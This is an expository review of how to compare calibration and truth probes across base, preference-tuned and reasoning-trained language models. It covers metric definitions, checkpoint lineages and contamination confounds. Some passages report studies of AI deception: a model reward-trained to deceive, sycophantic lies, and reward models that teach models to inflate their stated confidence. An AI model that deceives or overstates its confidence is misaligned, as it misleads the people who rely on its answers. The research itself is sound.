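# Comparing calibration and truth probes across base, preference-tuned and reasoning-trained language models: measurement confounds and how to control them

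## What is being compared, and which differences have been reported

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers build one in stages, and researchers compare the model before and after a stage to see what the stage changed. Two of these comparisons concern truth. Researchers check whether the model's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right, and they look inside the network for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The published results conflict, sometimes directly. Some of the conflict presumably reflects real differences between models. But it is also hard to measure a model the same way before and after tuning, so a difference in measurement can be mistaken for a difference between the models.

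### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to act as an assistant. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, because some text, such as exam papers, consists of one question after another.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example prompts with answers, which the model learns to imitate. Developers usually introduce a chat template at this stage, consisting of the special tokens and role labels that wrap user and assistant messages. Preference tuning then trains the model using judgments of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, the reward model, learns from those judgments to score answers, and reinforcement learning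 trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the judged pairs, without a separate reward model. An instruct model has gone through SFT and usually preference tuning, and many studies do not separate the two stages.

Reasoning training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward depends on whether a checkable final answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with unit tests, formal logic, games and factual questions that a database lookup can settle as domains with checkable answers. The check replaces the reward model, which removes the errors of a learned judge, but a model can still pass a weak test with a wrong answer.

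One widely used algorithm for this stage is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer $i$ gets a score relative to its group, which Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, write as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward, $m$ the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then $m$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The model's confidence appears nowhere in this sum. A lucky guess earns as much as a sound derivation.

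Not every model passes through all the stages, so the unit of comparison matters. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists DeepSeek-R1 as a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, and IBM's Granite 3.2 as having both instruct and reasoning tuning. A checkpoint is a model's saved weights at the end of a stage or partway through it. A lineage is a set of checkpoints, each trained from the one before, so that neighbours differ by one known stage. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses a lineage of three checkpoints: the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, an SFT version (zephyr-7b-sft-full), and a version trained with SFT and then DPO (zephyr-7b-dpo-full).

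There is a theoretical reason to expect the last step, DPO, to affect confidence most. Pretraining and SFT both minimise a proper loss, which a model can minimise only by giving each outcome its true frequency. The DPO loss is not proper, because it rewards making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other one, regardless of how likely the preferred answer is to be true.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes an influential view that a model learns what it knows in pretraining, while later stages mainly teach it format and style. If that is right, tuning should change the model's output but leave its internal representation of the facts largely unchanged.

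### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the number between 0 and 1 that a researcher takes as the model's probability that an answer is correct. On a multiple-choice question, it can be the probability the model assigns to the answer's token, such as "B". For other questions, the researcher may ask the model for a percentage or count how often repeated samples agree.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7, 70% should be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that calibration is separate from accuracy: a model that always has confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to trust.

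The usual picture is the reliability diagram. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, an overconfident one below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

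Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. For confidence, the positive cases are the correct answers. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

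A small example shows how the three differ. A model answers ten questions and gets six right. It gives four answers a confidence of 0.9, and three of them are right. It gives another four a confidence of 0.7, and two are right. It gives the last two a confidence of 0.5, and one is right.

- ECE: the gaps between accuracy and confidence are 0.15, 0.20 and 0. Weighted by bin size, 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.14.
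- Brier score: the squared errors add up to 0.84 in the first group (three of 0.01 and one of 0.81), 1.16 in the second and 0.50 in the third. The total of 2.50 over ten answers gives 0.25.
- AUROC: six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 11 and ties in 8, so the score is (11 + 4) / 24 = 0.625.

Now keep the same ten answers and change only the confidence.

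| Confidence in the three groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 | 0.374 | 0.377 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

In the second row, confidence is saturated, close to 1 on every question. The ECE is more than twice that of the first row, but the ranking is unchanged, so the AUROC is the same. AUROC alone would show no difference between the two models. The third row has a perfect ECE and the best Brier score of the three, but its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

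Papers calculate ECE in different ways. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, put an equal number of predictions in each of ten bins and count only the model's top answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, use ten bins of equal width and count all four options of every question. The two papers' ECE values would therefore measure different quantities even if neither had any estimation error.

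### What a truth probe measures

A truth probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on a model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. The activations are the numbers that each layer computes at each token position.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give the standard procedure. They write simple statements from templates ("The city of [city] is in [country]"), half of the work being to keep them unambiguous, and label each one true or false. They run every statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, over the punctuation that ends the sentence. The simplest probe is then a subtraction. With $\mu^+$ the average activation over true statements and $\mu^-$ the average over false ones, the truth direction is

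$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

and a new statement with activation $x$ gets the score $\theta^\top x$, which a logistic function can squeeze into the range from 0 to 1. The common alternative is logistic regression, which fits the weights to separate the two classes.

Researchers score the probe on statements that were not in its training data. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses AUROC, and compares two truth directions by the angle between them (cosine similarity) and by transfer, which means training the probe on one task and scoring it on another. Transfer is the harder test, and it guards against a probe that has learned something merely correlated with truth, most obviously how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark found that the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to their city statements correlated with truth at 0.85. For the same statements with "not" inserted,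 the correlation was −0.63, because a model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe for likely text would therefore do well on the original statements and fail on the negated ones.

The probe itself might also create the direction, since a classifier with thousands of inputs can fit almost anything. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested this by giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights. Four kinds of probe on the random network scored AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements, compared with 1.0 for all four on the trained network. The information therefore comes from the model's training, but this test doesn't show whether the model uses it when it answers.

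Because of that gap, probe accuracy and calibration are different measurements. To measure calibration, researchers have the model answer questions and score its confidence in its answers. To test a probe, they only need the model to process statements, and they supply the labels and the classifier themselves. Papers report AUROC for both, but calibration papers use it to measure how well confidence ranks the model's right answers above its wrong ones, while probe papers use it to measure how well activations rank true statements above false ones. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a high probe AUROC does not even show that the probe's own scores are calibrated.

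In Laubrock's comparison of six base models with their post-trained versions, post-training changed how accurately the models answered in ways that probe scores alone would not have shown. On the truth of statements with and without negation, probes scored at or near the maximum in every model. Several base models did not match this accuracy in their answers, and post-training corrected that. On a second task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, probes again separated the classes well, but post-training made the answers worse. It lowered d′, a measure of how well a judge tells two classes apart, by 0.34 on average.

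### Six reported differences

The literature on tuning, calibration and truth contains six claims that recur, and some of them contradict one another.

1. Instruct models are less calibrated than base models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found this in all six model pairs they tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects.
2. Preference tuning is the cause. In the Mistral lineage described above, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found the DPO model significantly miscalibrated and the base and SFT-only models better calibrated.
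3. Reasoning training improves calibration. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found reasoning models better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings.
4. Reasoning training damages calibration. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and saw its average confidence on competition mathematics climb from about 0.88 to above 0.98, with overconfidence growing too; *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports damage from GRPO-style training.
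5. Truth directions survive tuning. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found highly similar directions in base, SFT and instruct models, and a direction from the base model still worked in the tuned ones.
6. Tuning reorganises truth directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on other kinds of truth and tested them on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to match the user's. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models and 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

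The last two findings may be compatible, since Du and colleagues studied plain factual statements and Ying and colleagues studied a kind of lie that arises largely from conversation. The second claim is less well supported than its frequent repetition suggests. The evidence for it here comes from one lineage, and *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) finds that SFT can significantly degrade calibration without any preference tuning. Some papers also repeat the claim without adding evidence for it. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), for example, studies four open models chosen because each had undergone RLHF or DPO and was notably badly calibrated. Models chosen this way are suitable for testing a remedy, but they cannot show what caused the bad calibration.

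### The GPT-4 figure

Much of the first claim's authority comes from one figure in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which shows calibration plots for the pretrained and post-trained models on the same subset of MMLU. Each plots the accuracy within each bin against the model's confidence in each of the choices A, B, C and D, taken from its log probabilities. The pretrained model's points lie close to the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. The post-trained model's points clearly depart from it, and the ECE is about ten times as large, at 0.074. According to the caption, post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

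The figure describes a model from early 2023 and omits most of what a reader would need to interpret the gap. OpenAI did not say which MMLU questions were in the subset, or how many. It also did not say whether the two models saw the same prompt, whether that prompt contained worked examples, or whether the post-trained model received its questions inside a chat template. The scoring is also unclear. Each question contributes four points to the plot, and for a strong model most of these are wrong options that it easily and correctly gives near-zero confidence. If the ECE weights all the points equally, these easy cases lower both values. The report also withholds the training method, so the figure cannot be used to separate the effects of SFT and RLHF.

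A change in accuracy probably did not cause the change in ECE, assuming the MMLU subset behaved like the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tested. On those exams, the base model and the RLHF model were equally accurate on average.

How well calibrated a model looks also depends on the baseline. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on US medical licensing questions and found GPT-4 better calibrated. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

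In 2026, three years after the GPT-4 report, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cited it for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. They also checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and OLMo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calls worse calibration after reinforcement learning a "common empirical finding". One of its two references is Kadavath and colleagues, who examined RLHF models in what they describe as a quick experiment and largely corrected the miscalibration with a single temperature adjustment. The claim may well be true of current models, but frontier developers have mostly stopped publishing calibration results, so the evidence has to come from open-weight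 models.

### Confounds, and why their direction matters

A confound is something other than training that differs between the compared measurements and could explain the difference in their results. For example, if a researcher gives the base model a bare question and the instruct model the same question inside a chat template, a higher expected calibration error (ECE) for the instruct model could come from the tuning, the template or both.

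A confound can make models appear to differ when they don't. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares a version of Llama-3.1-8B that was trained through rewards to deceive with one that was only instructed to. At the position where the answer begins, a truth probe scored an AUROC of 0.000 on the first and between 0.985 and 0.998 on the second. An AUROC of zero means that the probe ranks every false case above every true one, so reversing its sign would make it perfect. Training had therefore neither destroyed nor hidden the truth. The difference at this position disappeared when the paper compared models that behaved alike, because models that deceived on every trial under instruction showed the same inversion. At a position away from the answer, a smaller difference averaging 0.12 remained after matching, with the reward-trained model less inverted.

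A confound can also hide or shrink a difference. Ma and colleagues note that ECE may fall during reinforcement learning simply because accuracy rises. For example, suppose a model's confidence rises from 0.88 to 0.98, the two levels in their paper, while its accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.70, figures invented here for illustration. If the model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE falls from 0.38 to 0.28, even though it has become more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Refusals can also distort the comparison. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that models attempt far more questions after reasoning training, so the two ECE values cover different sets of questions unless the researcher restricts both to the questions attempted before and after training.

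The direction of a confound matters as much as its size. A reported difference is more secure if it appears despite a confound that would shrink it, but the effect of a confound that enlarges it has to be subtracted. The six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested contain both cases. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, which by itself should tend to lower the ECE of an overconfident model. ECE rose anyway, so the gain in accuracy cannot explain the result. The chat template, however, widened the gap. The instruct models' ECE was on average 15.8 points above the base models' with the template and 13.1 points above without it, so the template accounts for about a sixth of the average gap. In Llama 3.1 70B it accounts for more than half, since tuning alone raised the ECE from 0.057 to 0.080 and the template raised it further to 0.109.

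## Choosing the checkpoints and the test questions

The first confounds can enter before any measurement, when a researcher chooses which models to compare and which questions to ask them.

### Checkpoints one stage apart

Developers usually release a base model and a finished assistant, with several stages of training in between. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), is a typical example. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. AI2 pretrained the model on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final pretraining stage called mid-training. It then applied SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR, the first on mathematics and instruction-following and the second on mathematics alone. If the finished model is worse calibrated than the base model, any of these four later steps could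 be responsible, or two of them could have changed calibration in opposite directions.

A lineage with public checkpoints removes most of this ambiguity. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists ten lineages whose developers have published every stage after pretraining: OLMo 2 at four sizes, Olmo 3 at two, Tülu 2 at two, Tülu 3 and Zephyr. The paper is about dialect, but its method also applies to calibration. It measures how far a model's replies pick up the user's variety of English, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do. For British spelling, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.171 as a base model, 0.120 after SFT, 0.058 after DPO and 0.060 after RLVR. From the first and last scores alone, we could tell only that post-training reduced the habit. The scores in between show that SFT accounts for about 0.05 of the fall,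 DPO for about 0.06 and RLVR for none of it.

The step from base to SFT usually brings in the chat template as well, so the step from SFT to DPO, where the template stays fixed, is the cleaner comparison. Results from one model size may also not hold across its family. Kou and colleagues calculated whether each DPO update favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching stigmatised dialects. The unadjusted figure was positive in nine lineages and negative in OLMo 2 32B, where it turned positive only after they adjusted for how likely each reply already was. A researcher who had tested only the 32B model, without the adjustment, would have reached the opposite conclusion. The Mistral result for DPO could mislead in the same way, because it comes from one lineage at one size.

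Researchers also pool training stages when they don't have to. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) compares base and aligned models by their branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways to continue a text at each step. Its aligned OLMo 2 model is the DPO version, so the ratio of base to aligned branching factor reflects SFT and DPO together, even though AI2 released a checkpoint after each stage.

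### Labels that mislead

Developers often save curated text for the end of pretraining, and this can include instructions with answers or worked solutions to maths problems. A model labelled "base" that was trained on a lot of this text already does part of what SFT is supposed to teach.

Pythia and Qwen2.5-7B show the extremes of this difference. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested Pythia, a suite of base models made for research, on MMLU. At every size up to 12 billion parameters, accuracy was only slightly better than guessing, which they attributed to the lack of instruction training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B, also nominally a base model, only the first 40% of a competition problem. It finished the question, wrote out a solution and put the final answer in a box.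 If answering in this style changes a model's confidence, some of that change has already happened in the Qwen base model, and a comparison that starts from it will underestimate the effect of SFT. Researchers can check for this in OLMo 2 because AI2 also released the checkpoint from just before mid-training.

The term "reasoning model" is just as loose. Some reasoning models have been through RLVR, while others were made by distillation, in which a developer fine-tunes an ordinary model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama models are distilled. Yang places them among reasoning-oriented models and finds that on MMLU they have a lower branching factor than aligned models that answer directly, at every output length compared. This finding is about SFT on unusual data, so it isn't evidence about RLVR. The main theoretical worry about RLVR, that the reward doesn't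 depend on confidence, doesn't apply to a model that learned by imitation.

Each training stage changes the data as well as the objective. In OLMo 2 1B, for example, the RLVR stage is reinforcement learning mostly on mathematics. If calibration on maths questions changes at that stage, the cause could be the reward or the extra practice at maths. Separating the two would require a control run, such as SFT on the same problems, which a lineage does not include.

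### Which stage does the damage

Zhu and colleagues trained their own small series of models from LLaMA-7B, varying both the training stage and the data. For SFT they used either Alpaca, which a GPT-3 model generated from 175 seed tasks, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote, and they cut both datasets to the same size. They measured ECE on predicting a token in ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and answering MMLU questions with five worked examples in the prompt.

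SFT generally made calibration worse while accuracy stayed roughly stable, so a change in accuracy does not explain the result. How much worse depended on details that a label like "SFT" leaves out:

- Fully fine-tuning on Alpaca did the most harm, and OpenAssistant did less. The paper attributes this to Alpaca's repetitiveness, though mostly on intuition and a plot of how the responses cluster.
- More epochs (passes through the data) meant more harm. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the base model after one epoch, then got worse.
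- With LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, further epochs often moved ECE by only about 0.001.

Zhu and colleagues then continued from the Alpaca model with RLHF for three epochs and found no significant further rise in ECE. This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless to calibration, though people cite it for that. The RLHF run used LoRA, which the same paper had found to harm calibration less than full fine-tuning, and its preference data consisted of ranked responses to the same Alpaca instructions. A full-weight run on more varied data might well raise ECE more, as DPO did in the Mistral lineage, where the checkpoint names indicate full fine-tuning.

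*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has better evidence on preference tuning, but it measures a different kind of confidence: a number from 0 to 10 that the model states after each answer. The paper used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, to compare two pairs of neighbouring checkpoints: a Llama 3 8B model after SFT and after RLHF, and Tülu 2 7B after SFT and after DPO. The SFT models gave numbers across the scale, while the preference-tuned models gave mostly numbers at the top.

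To find out why, they tested the reward models on pairs of responses from RewardBench, where one response in each pair is marked as better. They attached made-up confidence scores to the responses. When the same response appeared once with a high score (7 to 10) and once with a low one (0 to 3), the reward models consistently preferred the high-scored version, even when the response was the worse one in its pair. A language model trained against such a reward model can earn more reward by stating high confidence.

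This could still be a coincidence, so the most useful part of the paper is the intervention. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model with a loss that penalises the bias. Write $R(y, h)$ for the reward of response $y$ with a high confidence score attached and $R(y, l)$ for the same response with a low one. With $y_c$ the better response and $y_r$ the worse, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big) + \log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)\right]$$

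where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss is small when the reward model prefers high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. They then ran RLHF twice from the same SFT checkpoint, on prompts that included the same requests for confidence, once with the original reward model and once with the corrected one. The corrected reward gave lower ECE. Against standard RLHF, it lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 6.44 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 2.73. Changing the reward changed the overconfidence, which is about as direct as attribution gets in this literature.

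These two studies are compatible because they measure confidence differently. Zhu and colleagues use token probabilities, and Leng and colleagues use the confidence the model states in its written answer. SFT may disturb the token probabilities while preference tuning inflates the stated confidence. Researchers who claim that a particular training stage harms calibration therefore need to say how they measured confidence.

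### How leaked questions distort calibration

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in training data. The usual concern is that it inflates accuracy, but it can also raise or lower ECE, depending on what leaked.

Test questions that were in a model's training data can make it look better or worse calibrated than it is. For example, a hypothetical model might be 80% confident and 60% accurate on questions it has never seen, for an ECE of 0.20. If 30 of the 100 test questions were in its training data along with their answers, the model might get all 30 right with 99% confidence. With those questions in their own bin, ECE would fall to 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.14. If the training data included the questions but not the answers, the model's confidence on them might rise to 95% while its accuracy stayed at 60%. ECE would then rise to 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.35, or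 about 0.25.

Now compare it with a base model whose ECE on fresh questions is 0.05, so that the true gap is 0.15.

| What leaked | Base ECE | Tuned ECE | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Questions and answers, into pretraining (both models) | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Questions and answers, into SFT data only | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Familiar questions only, affecting the tuned model | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

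A leak that both models share still shrinks the gap, because it adds questions that both answer correctly and confidently.

Leaks at different training stages also leave different traces. In pretraining, a model learns to predict every token, so it learns both the question and the answer from a leaked exam page. SFT commonly trains only on the response, so the model can learn the answer without learning to predict the question. *LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) tests how this difference affects leak detection. Its method uses only the text of the question. If a model has memorised a text, each token becomes highly predictable after the first few words, and the method converts this pattern into a score. A score below 1 counts as a probable leak.

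In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 7B on seven new reasoning puzzles, showing it each puzzle 30 times. Training on questions and answers raised accuracy and moved the average score from 2.98 to −0.83, a clear detection. Training on the questions alone also triggered the detector but did not change accuracy. Training on the answers alone raised accuracy without a detectable change in the score. A clean result from a question-based detector is therefore weak evidence that the SFT data is free of leaks, which would affect the tuned model but not the base.

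The alternative is to look at the answers, but this can mistake confidence for memorisation, which is a particular problem for calibration research. CDD, for example, samples several answers to a question and treats near-identical ones as a sign of memorisation. When Yax and colleagues ran it on a Qwen2.5 instruct model and MMLU, it flagged every group of questions, including those they had never trained the model on, because the model was confident. If preference tuning makes a model more confident, such a detector will report more contamination after tuning whether or not any exists.

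### Memory that reasoning training brings out

The best-documented leak involves Qwen models and mathematics, a combination used in much of the research on reasoning training. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, and checked whether they could supply the rest word for word. They repeated the test on a version of LiveMathBench released after the models.

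| Model | Test set | Finishes the question exactly | Gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

No amount of mathematical skill lets a model answer half of a set of questions whose endings it hasn't seen.

A leak of test questions in pretraining can look like an effect of reasoning training. Wu and colleagues trained models with deliberately useless rewards, in one run giving each answer a 1 or 0 at random. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose noticeably for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained little or got worse. Part of the rise was only adaptation to the chat template, since Qwen already did much better without the template before this training. Wu and colleagues then built RandomCalculation,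 a test of freshly generated arithmetic that could not have leaked. On this test, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards quickly reduced the model's ability.

Contamination may also affect the evidence that reasoning training damages calibration. Ma and colleagues found this damage in Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same contamination pattern in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but no memorisation effect in LLaMA or OLMo. Recalling memorised answers could account for some of the rise in confidence that Ma and colleagues saw. It doesn't obviously explain the rise in overconfidence, because remembering correct answers should reduce overconfidence. Repeating the experiment on an OLMo model would test whether contamination contributed to the result.

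### What survives later training

Banaei and colleagues tested whether later training stages erase what a model has memorised or leave it unchanged. They started from the OLMo 2 1B checkpoint before mid-training and repeated that stage with the same data in the same order, but with some documents inserted. They chose these at random, one from each of 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty. AI2's own run, which did not include the inserted documents, served as the control.

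For each document $d$, the gain $\tau(d)$ is the difference in average log-likelihood per token between the new run and the control. The effect of exposure is the average difference in gain between the inserted document and its partner:

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\tau(d_{i,\text{in}})-\tau(d_{i,\text{out}})\big]$$

Subtracting the partner matters because papers from the repository arXiv that neither run had seen still gained 0.042 in the new run, more than the 0.023 that insertion itself added for arXiv papers. They gained because most of the inserted text was of the same kind. Training on many similar questions can therefore make a test question easier for a model that has never seen it, even if the question is called "fresh".

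Banaei and colleagues then put both runs through AI2's official SFT, DPO and RLVR. The table covers previously unseen documents that they inserted once. The AUROC measures how well the inserted documents can be distinguished from their partners.

| After | Effect per token | Share remaining | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.767 |
| SFT | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.731 |
| DPO | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.708 |
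| RLVR | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.697 |

An effect of 0.0221 means each token becomes about 2% more probable, which is tiny. But the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. At 32 copies it was 0.73, enough to double the probability of each token. Popular benchmark questions probably have many copies online.

Most of the effect survived post-training, so using a later checkpoint does not remove the contamination. The effect dipped at SFT and recovered at DPO, which means the same leak can affect neighbouring checkpoints by different amounts. The effect on individual pairs after RLVR correlated only 0.32 with the effect before post-training. If a researcher dropped the questions that the base model seemed to remember, the tuned model might therefore still remember others.

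All this comes from one small model, and the outcome is the likelihood of documents. Confidence in answers might behave differently.

### Does contamination change confidence?

Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, tested confidence directly. For each benchmark question, another model writes a paraphrase with the same answer. The tested model answers both versions, and after each one the researchers ask it whether its answer is correct and record the probability it assigns to "Yes". A paired t-test then checks whether confidence is higher on the original wording. If the model was not trained on the benchmark, its confidence should not differ systematically between the two wordings.

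To validate the test, they deliberately contaminated two chat models by training them on the answers to 1,000 questions from WMDP, a dataset newer than the models. LogProber misses this kind of leak. Both models became significantly more confident on the original wording (p = 6 × 10⁻⁸ for Llama 2 and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for Mistral). Neither was significantly more confident on the original wording of questions left out of the training, and before the contamination the models showed no difference on either set. The test still worked with samples of 100 questions.

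The test gave a significant result in 24 of the 60 combinations of ten open models and six benchmarks. Chance alone would produce about three. On MMLU, which many calibration studies use, the result was significant for four of the ten models. Zhang and colleagues withheld the models' names, so readers can't use the table to check a particular published gap. A p-value also doesn't show how large the rise in confidence was, and a clumsy paraphrase could lower confidence for reasons unrelated to memory.

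Another approach is to delete suspicious items and see whether the finding changes. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) did this for its own test, LifeEval, which is based on US life tables. A model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and gives its confidence that the guess is within a certain number of years. The tables are public, so a model might have memorised them. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, checked the reasoning in 8,261 responses from 11 models and found strong evidence of specific table values in 22%, weak evidence in 27% and none in 51%.

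Overconfidence remained when they kept only the last group, and it still tended to grow with difficulty, so memorisation did not cause the general pattern. The results for individual models are much harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B's ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.093, probably because the remaining questions were easier rather than because memorised answers had been removed. Its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 66.3% while its confidence rose only from 72.0% to 74.1%, and removing memorised answers should not make a model more accurate.

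Memorisation is a bigger problem when comparing reasoning models with others. The judge found strong evidence of it in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses and in 0.7% of those from DeepSeek-V3, a chat model that shares its pretraining. Longer reasoning may give a model more opportunity to recall the table. R1 was better calibrated on the full test, with an ECE of 0.031 against 0.124, and the difference was almost the same after the deletions, at 0.034 against 0.130. This similarity is encouraging, but R1's second figure is based on 45 answers and V3's on 709. Only three questions were clean for all five reasoning models.

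These contamination studies show that leaks survive tuning and can raise confidence. None of them measured how much a leak changes the calibration gap between two training stages, so they give no figure to subtract from a published gap.

### Making the choice

The best option at present is a fully public model lineage, with every neighbouring pair of checkpoints measured at more than one model size. If a developer has released only a base and an instruct model, comparing them is still worthwhile, but any difference can be attributed only to post-training as a whole. Adding a lineage from a family with no known leaks of test questions also helps, since a finding that appears only in Qwen models on maths is suspect.

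The questions should be newer than the training data of the latest checkpoint, including its SFT and preference data. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could finish 20% of the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but none of the 2025 problems. Each year's set has only 30 problems, though, or three for each of ten confidence bins. Generated questions such as those in RandomCalculation can be produced in larger numbers, and the researcher can set their difficulty through the number of steps, but they test only arithmetic. Private questions take longer to leak, but Zhang and colleagues point out that other people can't check their quality.

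When a researcher has to use an old benchmark, for example to compare results with earlier papers, they can test every checkpoint on both the original questions and paraphrased versions. If the calibration gap is 0.09 on the originals and 0.13 on the paraphrases, memorised wording was probably hiding part of the gap. This correction will tend to be too small, because memory does not depend entirely on wording. When Banaei and colleagues inserted papers in one text format and scored the same papers in another, about a third of the effect carried over.

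Finally, both models need to answer the same questions, which should vary in topic and difficulty. Michael and colleagues' results for the two DeepSeek models show how much the choice of questions matters.

| Question set | V3 accuracy | R1 accuracy | V3 ECE | R1 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (true/false trivia) | 83% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| SciQ (science trivia) | 97% | 98% | 0.11 | 0.04 |
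| SAT English | 95% | 94% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 35% | 95% | 0.32 | 0.05 |

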